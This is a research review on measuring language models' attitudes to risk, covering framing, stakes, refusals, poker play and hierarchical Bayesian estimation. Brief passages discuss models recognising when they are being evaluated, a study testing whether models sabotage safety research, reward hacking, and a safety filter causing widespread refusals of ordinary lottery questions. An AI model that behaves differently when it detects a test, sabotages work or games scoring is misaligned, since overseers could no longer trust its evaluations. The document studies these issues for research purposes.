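A stricter test of framing keeps the outcomes the same and changes only which of them the prompt mentions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* about health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each asks whether someone should take an important step, such as starting a treatment. They combined each scenario with four probabilities of success and three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts. A gain wording might mention a 60% chance of success, and the matching loss wording a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

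Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the answer in 32.4% of cases across seven models. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o mini, 33% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Random variation explains little of these changes. In a follow-up with three models, repeating the same prompt changed the answer in 7% of comparisons, while switching between gain and loss changed it in 34%.

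Only 0.63% of the pairs switched between yes and no. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", which again suggests that framing affects the strength of a preference more than its direction. But the answer format partly explains the low rate of reversals. A model that leans slightly towards yes in one wording and slightly towards no in the other can answer "uncertain" both times. If it had to choose between two letters, as in most lottery tests, the same small shift would look like a complete reversal.

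The effect is also the opposite of the one Tversky and Kahneman found, in which participants gambled more when the question described losses. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when the loss wording changed the advice, it made it less favourable to the risky step in 92% of cases, either from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. The results probably differ because Tversky and Kahneman described both options as losses, including the certain one, whereas the new prompts mention failure only for the risky step. An experimenter therefore can't correct for framing by assuming that loss wording always increases risk-taking.

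The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are compatible with the steadiness of reasoning models on lotteries. A lottery question gives both the payoffs and the odds, so a model can calculate which option has the higher expected value. Most of the advice scenarios don't say enough about the person's preferences to settle which option is better. The model has to judge how much a failed treatment or a wasted year would matter, and the wording can influence that judgement.

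Stating both probabilities in the same way reduced the rate of changed answers from 34% to 7%, about the level of random variation. This is not very surprising, since the gain and loss prompts then present the odds identically. It is still a useful precaution for lottery tests, and Mikaelson and colleagues already do this in their base prompt, which states the chances of winning 20 tokens and of winning nothing. Telling the models to work out the missing probability themselves helped less, and 23% of answers still changed.

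### Military, business and sporting scenarios

Payne tested whether framing effects depend on the subject of the question. He wrote three civilian and three geopolitical scenarios, plus a French version of one geopolitical scenario, and gave them to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). Each scenario has a safe, a moderate and a high-risk option with the same expected value. He scored these options 0, 1 and 2, and measured the framing effect as the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version. A positive figure means the model took more risk when facing losses.

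| Scenario | Lowest effect among the models | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 | +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 | +0.64 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 | +0.45 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.23 | +0.44 |
| Trade route | −0.36 | +0.08 |
| Business merger | −0.24 | +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.60 | −0.37 |

The largest effects in the table by far come from a sports game, which doesn't support the claim in Payne's abstract that military scenarios produce far larger effects than civilian ones. The career scenario produced the reverse effect, with every model more cautious in the loss version. The average effect in the border dispute fell from 0.43 in English to 0.19 in French, although some of that difference may be chance, since there were 25 answers per model and version.

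The sports result probably has more to do with the score than with the wording. In the gain version the game is tied, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A tied team can win by playing safely for a small lead, while a team that far behind has little to lose from an all-out attack. The models chose the riskiest strategy 86% of the time when behind and 1% when tied, roughly as a sensible coach might. The two versions describe different situations, so the result is weak evidence of a framing effect.

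Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in purely mathematical form, and the framing effect disappeared. He concludes that the effect comes from the language of the scenarios. The options' equal expected values probably made the language more influential, because a model that calculates them finds a three-way tie and has to choose on some other basis. In the scenarios, the size of a model's framing effect was not significantly related to how often it calculated expected value.

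### Which models and tasks still show these effects

Of the newest models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested for stability, all but Claude Opus 5 rarely change their answers when the wording or option order changes, if the lottery has stated payoffs and one option has the higher expected value. Conversational models are still sensitive to option order even on simple lotteries, at least in the versions tested up to GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Framing probably still affects reasoning models too when they give advice that doesn't rest on a clear calculation, since it changed about a third of the answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

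The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash don't settle how these models respond to gains and losses, because every version of the 20-token prompt offered only gains. A direct test would give the model 20 tokens, then have it choose between giving up 11 for certain and taking a 50% chance of losing all 20. The final amounts are the same as in a choice between a sure 9 tokens and the original gamble, so a model whose choices depend only on its final number of tokens should choose the same way in both.

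## Does an attitude measured on lotteries predict what a deployed system does?

GPT-5.6 Sol valued the 20-token gamble at about 9.5 tokens in almost every wording, but its attitude to that gamble may not carry over to other decisions. A deployed assistant will handle larger sums, other people's interests and unstated odds. A measured attitude helps a developer only if it also applies to decisions like these, or if the developer knows how it changes for them.

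Some change in risk attitude between tasks is reasonable. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that choosing between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 10 is different when the units are doses of life-saving medicine rather than dollars. A hospital with four patients who each need one dose should take the sure 4, because extra doses would be useless and getting none would be a disaster. An assistant that gambled in both cases would be easier to predict but worse at its job. Yet if an assistant is risk-neutral about dollars and cautious about medicine, a posterior based on dollar gambles, however narrow, will wrongly predict its choices about medicine.

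People's attitudes also vary between areas of life. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Dohmen and others that found correlations of about 0.5 between people's reported willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and finance. Someone's attitude in one area would therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in another. Lottery tests are worse predictors. A 2014 review by Holt and Laury found little evidence that people's choices in one lottery task match their choices in another or explain the risks they say they take in daily life. Clatterbuck and her co-authors therefore advise against relying on hypothetical lotteries to match AI agents to their users.

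### From $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models' attitudes to risk depend on the stakes by offering coin flips that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, such as $5 or $15 when the expected value was $10. The expected value ranged from $10 to $10 million. A chooser with a fixed r would give up the same percentage of it to avoid the risk at every size. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick came close to this, staying within 4% of risk neutrality. The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The table gives their approximate risk premiums and the values of r that would produce them.

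| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | r at $10 | r at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose an investor tries out Sonnet 5 on $10 gambles and then lets it handle a gamble with an expected value of $10 million. The investor would predict from the trial that it will turn down a sure $8 million, because a 10% risk premium puts its certainty equivalent at $9 million. In fact, it would accept any sure amount above about $7.6 million.

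Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious at high stakes only when the money was real. The models became more cautious even though every payoff was hypothetical. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing human behaviour described in their training data, or that training for good behaviour makes them more careful when the consequences are larger. They did not test either explanation.

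The form of the question also matters at small stakes. The prompt in this test stated the gamble's expected value and asked the model to accept or reject each sure amount. In a separate set of plain dollar gambles with an A-or-B answer, Sonnet 5's premium for a gamble of this size and shape was only about 3%. GLM-5.2's results differed more between the tests. Its r was 0.07 on the 20-token gamble, but 0.35 on a coin flip for $8, which it valued at about $2.75. On a coin flip for $400, which it valued at about $65, its r was 0.62.

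### Who benefits and what the tokens buy

The models in the 20-token test chose for themselves, for a person and for another AI system. Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 treated themselves and another AI alike. Opus 5 valued the gamble at 7.98 tokens for a person, 9.10 for itself and 9.48 for another AI. Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick took more risk with their own tokens than with another AI's.

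A credible interval for one kind of choice does not show whether the attitude differs in another. Kimi K3's choices for itself put its certainty equivalent between 9.39 and 9.81 tokens. Anyone who used that interval to predict its choices for a person would expect it to turn down a sure 8.5 tokens. It would usually accept them, because its certainty equivalent for a person is 7.76 tokens.

The researchers then told the models what the tokens would determine. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant either more computer processors or stronger steering of its future responses towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of 42 comparisons that passed quality checks, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards caution. When Opus 5 was itself the recipient, steering lowered its certainty equivalent by 1.06 tokens, compared with 0.51 for processors. Gemini reacted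 only to money for a person, and GPT-5.6 did not react to any of the stakes.

Mikaelson and colleagues report that the effects of the recipient and the consequence add up, which would let a developer predict many situations from a few measurements, but their calculation does not test this. For Gemini, choosing for a person lowers the value by 0.39 tokens, and attaching money lowers it by another 0.67, for a total of 1.06. Because the second step starts where the first one ends, the two must add up to the total whatever the model does.

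A real test of whether the effects of consequence and recipient add would check whether the same consequence has the same effect for different recipients. Adding processors lowered Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.51 tokens when it chose for itself and by 0.89 when it chose for another AI. The difference is modest, but it removes the gap between the two recipients, so the effects are not simply additive, at least for Opus 5.

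### From bare numbers to realistic scenarios

Thirteen scenarios presented the gambles as stories, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. In one, a medical policymaker chooses between a drug that adds 8.5 years of life on average and another that adds 15 years for half of patients and 2 for the rest. The researchers varied the certain outcome to find where each model switched from one option to the other. They also tested the models on 16 plain dollar gambles of different sizes and spreads, and used the results to predict what each model would choose in each scenario if the story made no difference.

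These predictions were good for some models. The story made no significant difference to Sonnet 5's answers in any of the thirteen scenarios, and it made one only in the pension fund scenario for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Predictions were also better for newer models. Across the scenarios and the token tests, context shifted the answers in 65 of 131 usable cases for seven older models, compared with 43 of 141 for their successors.

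Opus 5 was much harder to predict. In six of the thirteen scenarios it was strongly risk-averse, giving up more than 20% of the expected value, and in nine it was more cautious than its choices on plain gambles predicted. The largest departure was in a scenario about its own autonomy, which compared two sets of rules. One lets an AI system make a fixed number of decisions in every 100 without human review, and the other lets it make either 80 or 10, with even odds. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was close to 10, the gamble's worst outcome, although the average was 45.

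A power curve fitted to those answers would make Opus 5 look extraordinarily risk-averse, but its explanations suggest other reasons for its choices. In one answer, it chose a guaranteed 14 independent decisions over a gamble and wrote that it did not value making decisions alone for its own sake. It added that a set of rules that might contain errors was unreliable however the gamble turned out. If these are its real reasons, the answers reflect its view of human oversight and would be a poor guide to how it invests money.

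The predictions for the other models were good, but they were tested only on scenarios that stated both payoffs and gave even odds. A model could therefore ignore the story and compare two averages. An assistant deciding whether to install an untested software update doesn't have those numbers.

### When the model refuses to answer

The safety filter that stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from choosing tokens for itself also blocked 70% of its replies in the scenarios about AI systems and 33% in those about people. It blocked up to a third of replies for some plain gambles with no story, and neither the size nor the spread of the gambles explained which gambles were affected. In the scenario about autonomy, the refusal rate fell from 89% to 1% when the certain option came first.

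Refusals bias the estimate if they depend on what the model would have chosen; otherwise they only make it less precise. Suppose a chooser has r = 0.2 and choice noise of 1 token, and a filter blocks 80% of the replies in which the chooser would gamble but only 20% of those in which it would take the sure amount. The odds of gambling among the remaining replies are then a quarter of the true odds at every sure amount. Under the choice rule, this has the same effect as lowering the certainty equivalent by ln 4, or 1.39 tokens, from 8.41 to 7.02, so r appears to be 0.34. With 50 prompts at each sure amount from 5 to 15, the 95% credible interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.38, which excludes the true value.

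Mikaelson and colleagues think that Opus 5.5's refusals are reactions to the wording, not to the decision itself. That would make this kind of bias less likely, but it would also unbalance the experiment. If an experimenter asked the autonomy question equally often in both orders, to cancel out any effect of position, 90% of the answers left after refusals would come from prompts with the certain option first. Estimating the attitude separately for each order and then averaging the two estimates would restore the balance, provided that enough answers remain in both orders.

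When most answers are missing, it is safer to report how far the refusals could change the result. Opus 5.5 refuses 69% of the time when choosing for a person. If a model refuses at that rate at one sure amount and gambles in half of its remaining answers, its underlying rate of gambling could be anywhere between roughly 15% and 85%. If it refuses every call, the posterior is the same as the prior.

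Refusals complicate tests of behaviour as well as questionnaires. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the absence of sabotage is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it accepted.

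### Risk-taking in games

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Each player sees two private cards and, before any shared cards appear, decides whether to fold, match the current bet or raise. The researchers recorded how often each model voluntarily put chips into the pot at that stage and how often it raised. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands at a table with five copies of itself.

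The models had distinct and fairly steady styles. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered between 18% and 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. When six different models shared a table, four kept their usual style, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious.

The models also differed in how they responded to higher stakes. The researchers raised the larger of the two forced bets in each hand from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while every player still started with 1,000. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by nearly five percentage points per step. GPT-5.4 cut back more on raising than on entering, and Gemini barely changed. When the researchers instead reduced one player's starting chips, most models played more cautiously, but Gemini again hardly reacted.

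These styles are good evidence that models behave differently under uncertainty, but weaker evidence about their attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral player also folds bad hands, and the number of hands worth playing depends on the opponents and on how well the player judges the cards. At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands and Gemini won 8%, so playing more hands may have been better poker there. Larger forced bets also change which hands are worth playing, even for a risk-neutral player. Converting a participation rate into a value of r therefore requires a model of good play.

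Rong and colleagues did not give their poker players a lottery test, but one of those players, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also tested by Mikaelson and colleagues, apparently in a different version. It was close to risk-neutral on the 20-token gamble but one of the three most cautious models at poker. One case proves little, and even a lottery test of all six poker players would have given only weak evidence, because the rank correlation between lottery results and poker styles would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

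Telling a model to adopt an attitude to risk does seem to affect how it acts in a game. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B descriptions of a character who seeks or avoids risk. The copies then played a foraging game with nine locations, where larger rewards came with a higher risk of a predator attack. They had to learn that risk from experience. Across eight versions of the character, the appetite for risk estimated from the copies' choices rose steadily with the appetite described. This shows that an attitude set by instructions can carry over to a task without stated odds, but it does not show that a model's attitude without instructions also carries over.

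### When nobody states the odds

A lottery question states the probabilities, so the experimenter knows what the model is responding to. In most real decisions the model has to estimate them, and its choice then depends on both its beliefs and its attitude to risk. Suppose an agent values a chance of winning 20 tokens, with unstated odds, at 8 sure tokens. That valuation alone doesn't show whether the agent is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 40% chance of winning, or has an r of 0.24 and thinks the chance is 50%.

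An experimenter could ask the agent for its probabilities, but the answers help only if the agent acts on them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this with diagnosis tasks from four medical settings. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, what to do. If the reported probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, then among patients with the same reported probability, those the model chose to treat should be no more likely to be ill than the others.

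The test does not require the experimenter to know the model's utility function, and it allows for risk-averse choosers. The models' actions revealed information about the patients that their reported probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. For those models, asking for probabilities is probably a reasonable way to separate belief from attitude, at least in tasks of this kind.

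Yamin, Tang and colleagues build on the same idea in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They combine a model's reported probabilities with its decisions and fit the costs that best explain its choices. An experimenter could use this approach to estimate an attitude to risk from tasks that resemble deployment, without first turning them into lotteries.

### Preferences in questionnaires and in action

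The closest test of whether questionnaire results predict behaviour concerns social and environmental preferences. Abels and colleagues gave three open-weight models fifteen choice tests, ten established and five new, and three games with a scripted partner. Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost no weight in the games. In every game, the models kept more for themselves than predicted from the tests. Preferences estimated from one game were somewhat predictive of behaviour in the others.

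Clear instructions brought the results of the tests and games closer together but did not remove the differences. When the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.95 in the tests and 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about using a common resource. A weight of 1 would match the instruction perfectly.

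The same could happen with risk, although the study did not measure risk attitudes. It assumes that each extra unit of money is worth the same, so its estimates cannot account for caution. In the shared-loss game, players who contribute too little may lose part of their money at random. An AI system that contributed more to avoid that risk could appear to care more about the environment. Studying risk would require adding a risk attitude to the statistical model and testing it in games where caution and generosity lead to different choices.

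*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether five frontier models' preferences predict their donation advice, refusals and task performance in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They note that earlier studies often told models how to act, which makes it hard to distinguish a model's preferences from its ability to follow instructions. The same objection applies to the characters in the foraging game. Mikaelson and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that stated preferences do not correlate strongly with how models act as agents.

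Some of the mismatch may come from the format of the questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who studied 24 models, argue that forcing a choice between two options mixes real preferences with effects of the format. A lottery test that accepts only A or B has the same weakness.

### Does the model recognise a test?

A lottery question with a coin flip and a sure amount looks like an experiment. Mikaelson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Needham and others, which found that language models often detect when someone is evaluating them. If a model calculates expected value in tests it recognises but behaves more cautiously or recklessly elsewhere, additional lottery answers will only make the posterior more precise about its behaviour in tests.

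One of the sentences that Mikaelson and colleagues added to the 20-token prompt told the model that the question was part of an AI safety evaluation, another that it belonged to a study of AI risk preferences, and a third that it was a gambling simulation. The added sentences hardly changed the answers of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that comparison left out the most variable fifth of them, which may have included these three. The original prompt begins by telling the model that it is playing a choice game, so a model could have recognised that it was being tested even without an added sentence.

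The realistic scenarios only partly solve this problem, because a choice between two named options with exact payoffs and even odds still looks artificial. The poker study has the same weakness. Its prompt described the game as a closed research task and included an instruction not to refuse, which prevented missing answers but made the test obvious. A stronger experiment would place the same decision in ordinary work, such as a long coding job, and compare the model's choice there with its answer to the matching lottery question.

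### The missing link to agentic work

Nobody has yet shown that a risk attitude measured on lotteries predicts risky behavior in real agentic work. Mikaelson and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee" that it does. They plan to test whether their risk profiles predict violations of safety rules and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task as intended.

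The connection is plausible because an agent deciding whether to cheat has to weigh the reward against the chance of being caught. But its decision also depends on whether it notices the opportunity, how likely it thinks detection is and whether it objects to cheating at all. An agent with an r of zero might follow every rule, and a very cautious one might break a rule because it thinks failing the task is the greater danger.

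Mistakes can also look like risk-taking. A coding agent that deletes a database without making a backup may have accepted the risk knowingly, or it may not have realised that the deletion was permanent. The deletion is evidence about its attitude to risk only in the first case. A study linking lotteries to agentic work would therefore need to record what each agent believed about the danger before it acted.

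## How could a posterior take account of framing, and how would it be tested?

A posterior computed from a single prompt doesn't account for the shifts in measured risk attitude between wordings and tasks, which the last two sections described. A hierarchical model estimates the size of those shifts along with the attitude.

### One level and three kinds of variation

Suppose an experimenter measures a certainty equivalent C in several wordings w of several tasks t. A simple hierarchical model is

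C_wt = μ + a_w + b_t + e_wt.

Here μ is the overall level of the certainty equivalent. The wording effect a_w is how far wording w shifts the certainty equivalent from μ, and the task effect b_t is how far task t, such as choosing for a person, shifts it. The sampling error e_wt is the difference between the measured value and the one that unlimited draws would give. The model assumes that a_w, b_t and e_wt follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations s_w, s_t and s_e.

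More draws shrink only the sampling error, s_e. For a chooser with a choice noise of 1 token, 11 draws at each of the 11 sure amounts bring s_e down to about 0.3 tokens. The spread between wordings, s_w, measures instability and would be zero for a chooser that ignored wording. The spread between tasks, s_t, measures inconsistency, which may be reasonable. When tasks have payoffs in different units, the analyst can express each certainty equivalent as a position between the gamble's lower and higher payoffs, as Mikaelson and colleagues do. The analyst may also need a term for wordings that matter in one task but not in another.

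The Bayesian version puts priors on μ and the standard deviations, and Markov chain Monte Carlo returns a long list of plausible combinations of their values. To predict the result for an untried wording, the computer takes one combination from the list, draws a new wording effect using that combination's s_w, adds it to μ, and repeats this thousands of times. For a new task, it also draws and adds a new task effect. A deployer needs this prediction more than μ, because μ is an average over wordings and users write their own prompts.

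### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a language model's overall level is 9.1 tokens, the sampling error is 0.3 and the spread between wordings is 0.9. A developer wants to know how likely a measured certainty equivalent is to fall below 8 tokens, which corresponds to an r of about 0.24.

If the developer ignores wordings, 8 tokens is 1.1/0.3 = 3.67 standard deviations below the level, and the chance is about 1 in 8,000. For a new wording, the variances add up, and the standard deviation becomes

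√(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95 tokens.

Now 8 tokens is only 1.16 standard deviations below the level, and the chance is about 12%. Unlimited draws would remove the sampling error but lower the chance only to 11%.

This calculation assumes the overall level is known, but an experimenter has to estimate it. Averaging sixteen wordings gives a standard error of 0.95/√16, or about 0.24 tokens. The average is then known precisely, but the result from a seventeenth wording is no more likely to be close to it. The last row of the table adds an invented spread between tasks of 1.2 tokens.

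| What the developer predicts | Standard deviation (tokens) | Chance of a value below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A new measurement, ignoring wordings | 0.30 | 1 in 8,000 |
| The average over all wordings, estimated from sixteen | 0.24 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| A new wording, level known | 0.95 | 12% |
| A new wording, level estimated from sixteen wordings | 0.98 | 13% |
| A new wording, level estimated from one wording | 1.34 | 21% |
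| A new wording of a new task, level known | 1.53 | 24% |

The experimenter also has to estimate s_w, the spread between wordings. With sixteen wordings, a 95% interval for s_w would run from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, and allowing for this uncertainty raises the 13% to about 14%. With only five wordings, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.7 tokens, so the prior on s_w would strongly influence the prediction.

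It is therefore better to spread the answers over many wordings than to collect them all from one. Sampling three answers at each of eleven sure amounts in each of sixteen wordings would give 528 answers and estimate the overall level with a standard error of about 0.27 tokens. Collecting 550 answers from one wording would reduce the sampling error to about 0.14 tokens, but the level for that wording would typically differ from the overall level by 0.9 tokens.

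### What published estimates provide

Buchanan and Foster measured β, the risk aversion in their portfolio formula, for seven open-weight models, using three wordings for each. The compact version lists the figures tersely, and the neutral version replaces words such as "choose" with synonyms.

| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
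| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

These estimates all have standard errors of at most 0.0004, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B changes by 0.009 between wordings. For the earlier example of a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the compact wording raises the equivalent sure return from 1% to almost 10%, which makes the model nearly risk-neutral.

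A rough calculation from the table gives a typical standard deviation of 0.0024 between wordings for the same model. That alone would make averages over three wordings differ between models by about 0.0014, which is about how much the seven averages do differ. If wording affects all seven models equally, the data therefore contain no evidence that their attitudes differ. But Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B account for 90% of the variation between wordings. Among the other five, the averages differ by 0.0013, while wording alone would make them differ by only 0.0005. An analyst should therefore estimate a separate s_w for each language model instead of assuming one value for all.

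Mikaelson and colleagues come closer to a hierarchical estimate for tasks. They combine a model's results on 21 tasks in a random-effects analysis, a non-Bayesian relative of the hierarchical model. They weight each task by 1/(v + T), where v is the task's own sampling variance and T is the estimated variance between tasks. A large T makes the weights nearly equal, so a task with many consistent answers cannot dominate the average. The analysis has no separate term for wordings, and its interval shows the uncertainty in the average across tasks, not the range of results to expect on a new task.

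The difference is large for Claude Opus 5. Context changed its certainty equivalent by an average of −0.094 of the distance between the two payoffs, compared with bare gambles of the same size and spread (interval −0.150 to −0.038). If that interval is based on all 21 tasks, the standard deviation between tasks is about 0.12, and the 95% range for a new task would be roughly −0.36 to 0.17. On the 20-token gamble, the certainty equivalent could then be anywhere from about 7 tokens lower (more cautious) to 3 tokens higher (bolder).

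Wang and colleagues compute Bayesian posteriors, but they fit each language model separately and include no wording or task effects. In a separate 13-question survey of risk tolerance, they wrote five phrasings of each type of prompt to average out the effect of wording. Averaging gives a better estimate of μ, but a deployer also needs to know how much the five results differed.

### What the hierarchical model cannot repair

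The prediction for a new wording assumes that the wording resembles those in the test. In the appendix to Mikaelson and colleagues' study, 18 of the 30 structural rewrites change only the tone, so a spread estimated from all 30 would mostly reflect sensitivity to tone. Each rewrite also changes only one feature, whereas a user's prompt may differ in tone, layout and the way it states the odds at once. If each of the three had an independent effect with a standard deviation of 0.5 tokens, changing them together would give a standard deviation of 0.87 tokens.

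The prediction also assumes that nobody picks the wording to exploit the system. In the worked example, 11% of wordings push the true certainty equivalent below 8 tokens. A trader who tried sixteen wordings at random would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one that does this.

A normal distribution describes a mixture of separate decision rules badly. Suppose half of all wordings lead a language model to calculate expected value, which gives 10 tokens, and the other half lead it to a cautious rule that gives 8.2. The mean is 9.1 and the standard deviation is 0.9, as in the example. With a sampling error of 0.3, the hierarchical model predicts that a quarter of measurements will fall between 8.8 and 9.4 tokens, but only about 2% would. A deployer would learn more from finding out which wordings trigger which rule than from the mean and standard deviation.

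Opus 5's results look like such a mixture. Its results on all eight token tasks are within 0.04 of the prediction from bare gambles, while its result on the scenario about its own autonomy is 0.44 below. Opus 5 can also apply different rules to the same version of a task. The pension question offers a choice between a sure 5% a year and a fund with even chances of 12% and 2%. In one published answer, Opus 5 took the sure 5%, arguing that an investor with an r of about 5 would do the same. In the other, it chose the fund, arguing that even an investor with an r of 10 would prefer it.

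Both calculations are right, but they apply r = 5 over different periods. Applying it to the wealth left after ten years makes the fund worth about 3.7% a year, while applying it to a single year's growth makes it worth about 6.4%. A wording effect would treat this difference as noise.

Refusals that depend on the question, like those of Claude Opus 5.5, cause a different problem. If a language model refuses a wording every time, that wording contributes nothing to s_w, even though it may affect the model most. An analyst can model refusals and choices together, but has to assume how the two are related and cannot check that assumption because the answers are missing.

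After an update to the language model, the analyst can use the old posterior as a prior for the new version, but only after widening it to allow for changes between versions. The same applies to a new system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation starts. On the survey of risk tolerance, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with an aggressive one and 16 with a cautious one. That range is wider than any plausible effect of rewording a neutral prompt.

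### Simulated choosers and held-out wordings

The easiest test of the method uses simulated choosers whose attitudes the experimenter knows. The computer draws a level and a set of wording and task effects from the prior, generates answers to the planned questions, and runs the full analysis on them. Over 1,000 repetitions, about 950 of the 95% credible intervals should contain the true level. Intervals for the spreads and for predictions about new wordings should have the same coverage.

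An analysis that ignores wordings fails this test. With one wording per chooser and the figures from the worked example, its 95% interval would contain the overall level only about 46% of the time. Ten times as many draws would make the interval narrower but no better centred, so it would contain the level 16% of the time.

Some simulated choosers should also break the model's assumptions, for instance by answering at random or by following two separate rules. The method can't recover an attitude these choosers don't have, but the predictive checks described earlier should reveal that the model doesn't fit. The simulation should also include choosers that switch all at once. If a language model switches between 9 and 10 tokens in all sixteen wordings, treating the sixteen measurements as independent estimates would make the average look far more precise than it is. Fitting the hierarchical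 model directly to the answers avoids this, because the likelihood is flat between 9 and 10 tokens.

Simulations can test the statistics, but only real answers can show whether the assumed wording effects describe a particular language model. The experimenter leaves out one wording, fits the statistical model to the rest and predicts the missing result, repeating this for each wording. In the worked example, about fifteen of the sixteen results should fall inside their 95% prediction ranges. If the analysis counted only sampling error, about seven would. Leaving out a whole group of similar wordings, such as every version that states the odds as frequencies, is a harder test and closer to what happens in deployment. Wang and colleagues held out lotteries but not wordings, so their accuracy figures do not show how well predictions carry over to new wordings.

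### Models trained to a known attitude

A simulated chooser follows the analyst's formula exactly, which no language model does. A more realistic test would be to train a language model to have a chosen attitude to risk and check whether the method finds it.

The two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that Buchanan and Foster trained towards a target β provide such a test. For each pair of portfolios, they multiplied the difference in value under the target β by a constant to get the intended difference between the scores of the letters A and B. Training then reduced the gap between the model's actual score difference and the intended one. Penalties also discouraged the model from favouring a position, answering with anything other than a listed letter, or changing its odds when a useless third portfolio appeared.

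The table gives their estimates on new portfolio pairs, with the standard errors:

| Target β | Recovered β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the printed standard errors give intervals of about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.004527 to 0.004593, and neither contains its target. The estimates' errors are tiny in practical terms, changing the example portfolio's equivalent sure return by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But they are several times larger than the standard errors, so the standard errors understate the total error.

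The experiment can't show whether an error comes from the training or the measurement, since either may be slightly off. Simulated choosers don't have this problem because their attitudes are set exactly, so an experimenter should use both tests. The training also used the same utility formula and kind of question as the measurement. The experiment's success therefore shows that the method can find an attitude of the assumed form, but it is weaker evidence that the method would find an attitude of another form.

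A trained copy can have the right β and still have an unstable attitude to risk. An earlier version of the training, without most of the extra penalties, also came close to both targets, but in the nearly risk-neutral copy, adding a useless third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 4.6, judging by the average score. The final training reduced that factor to about 1.1. Buchanan and Foster do not report whether the trained copies keep their β in the compact and neutral wordings, where the untrained model's estimate changed so much. Checking this would be the most useful next test, and a quick one, since training the two final copies took 0.9 and 2.5 hours.

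Wang and colleagues trained six small models towards six known utility functions, among them power curves with r = 1, r = 0.71 and r = −5. They compared each model's choices with choices generated from the target function with some noise. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 92.2% of the choices for r = 1 after direct preference optimization, a training method that rewards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Predictions from the exact target function would match 94.3%. These scores measure agreement with choices, not whether a posterior would recover r, but models trained this way would be good subjects for testing that. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not work, so giving a model a known attitude to risk probably requires training.

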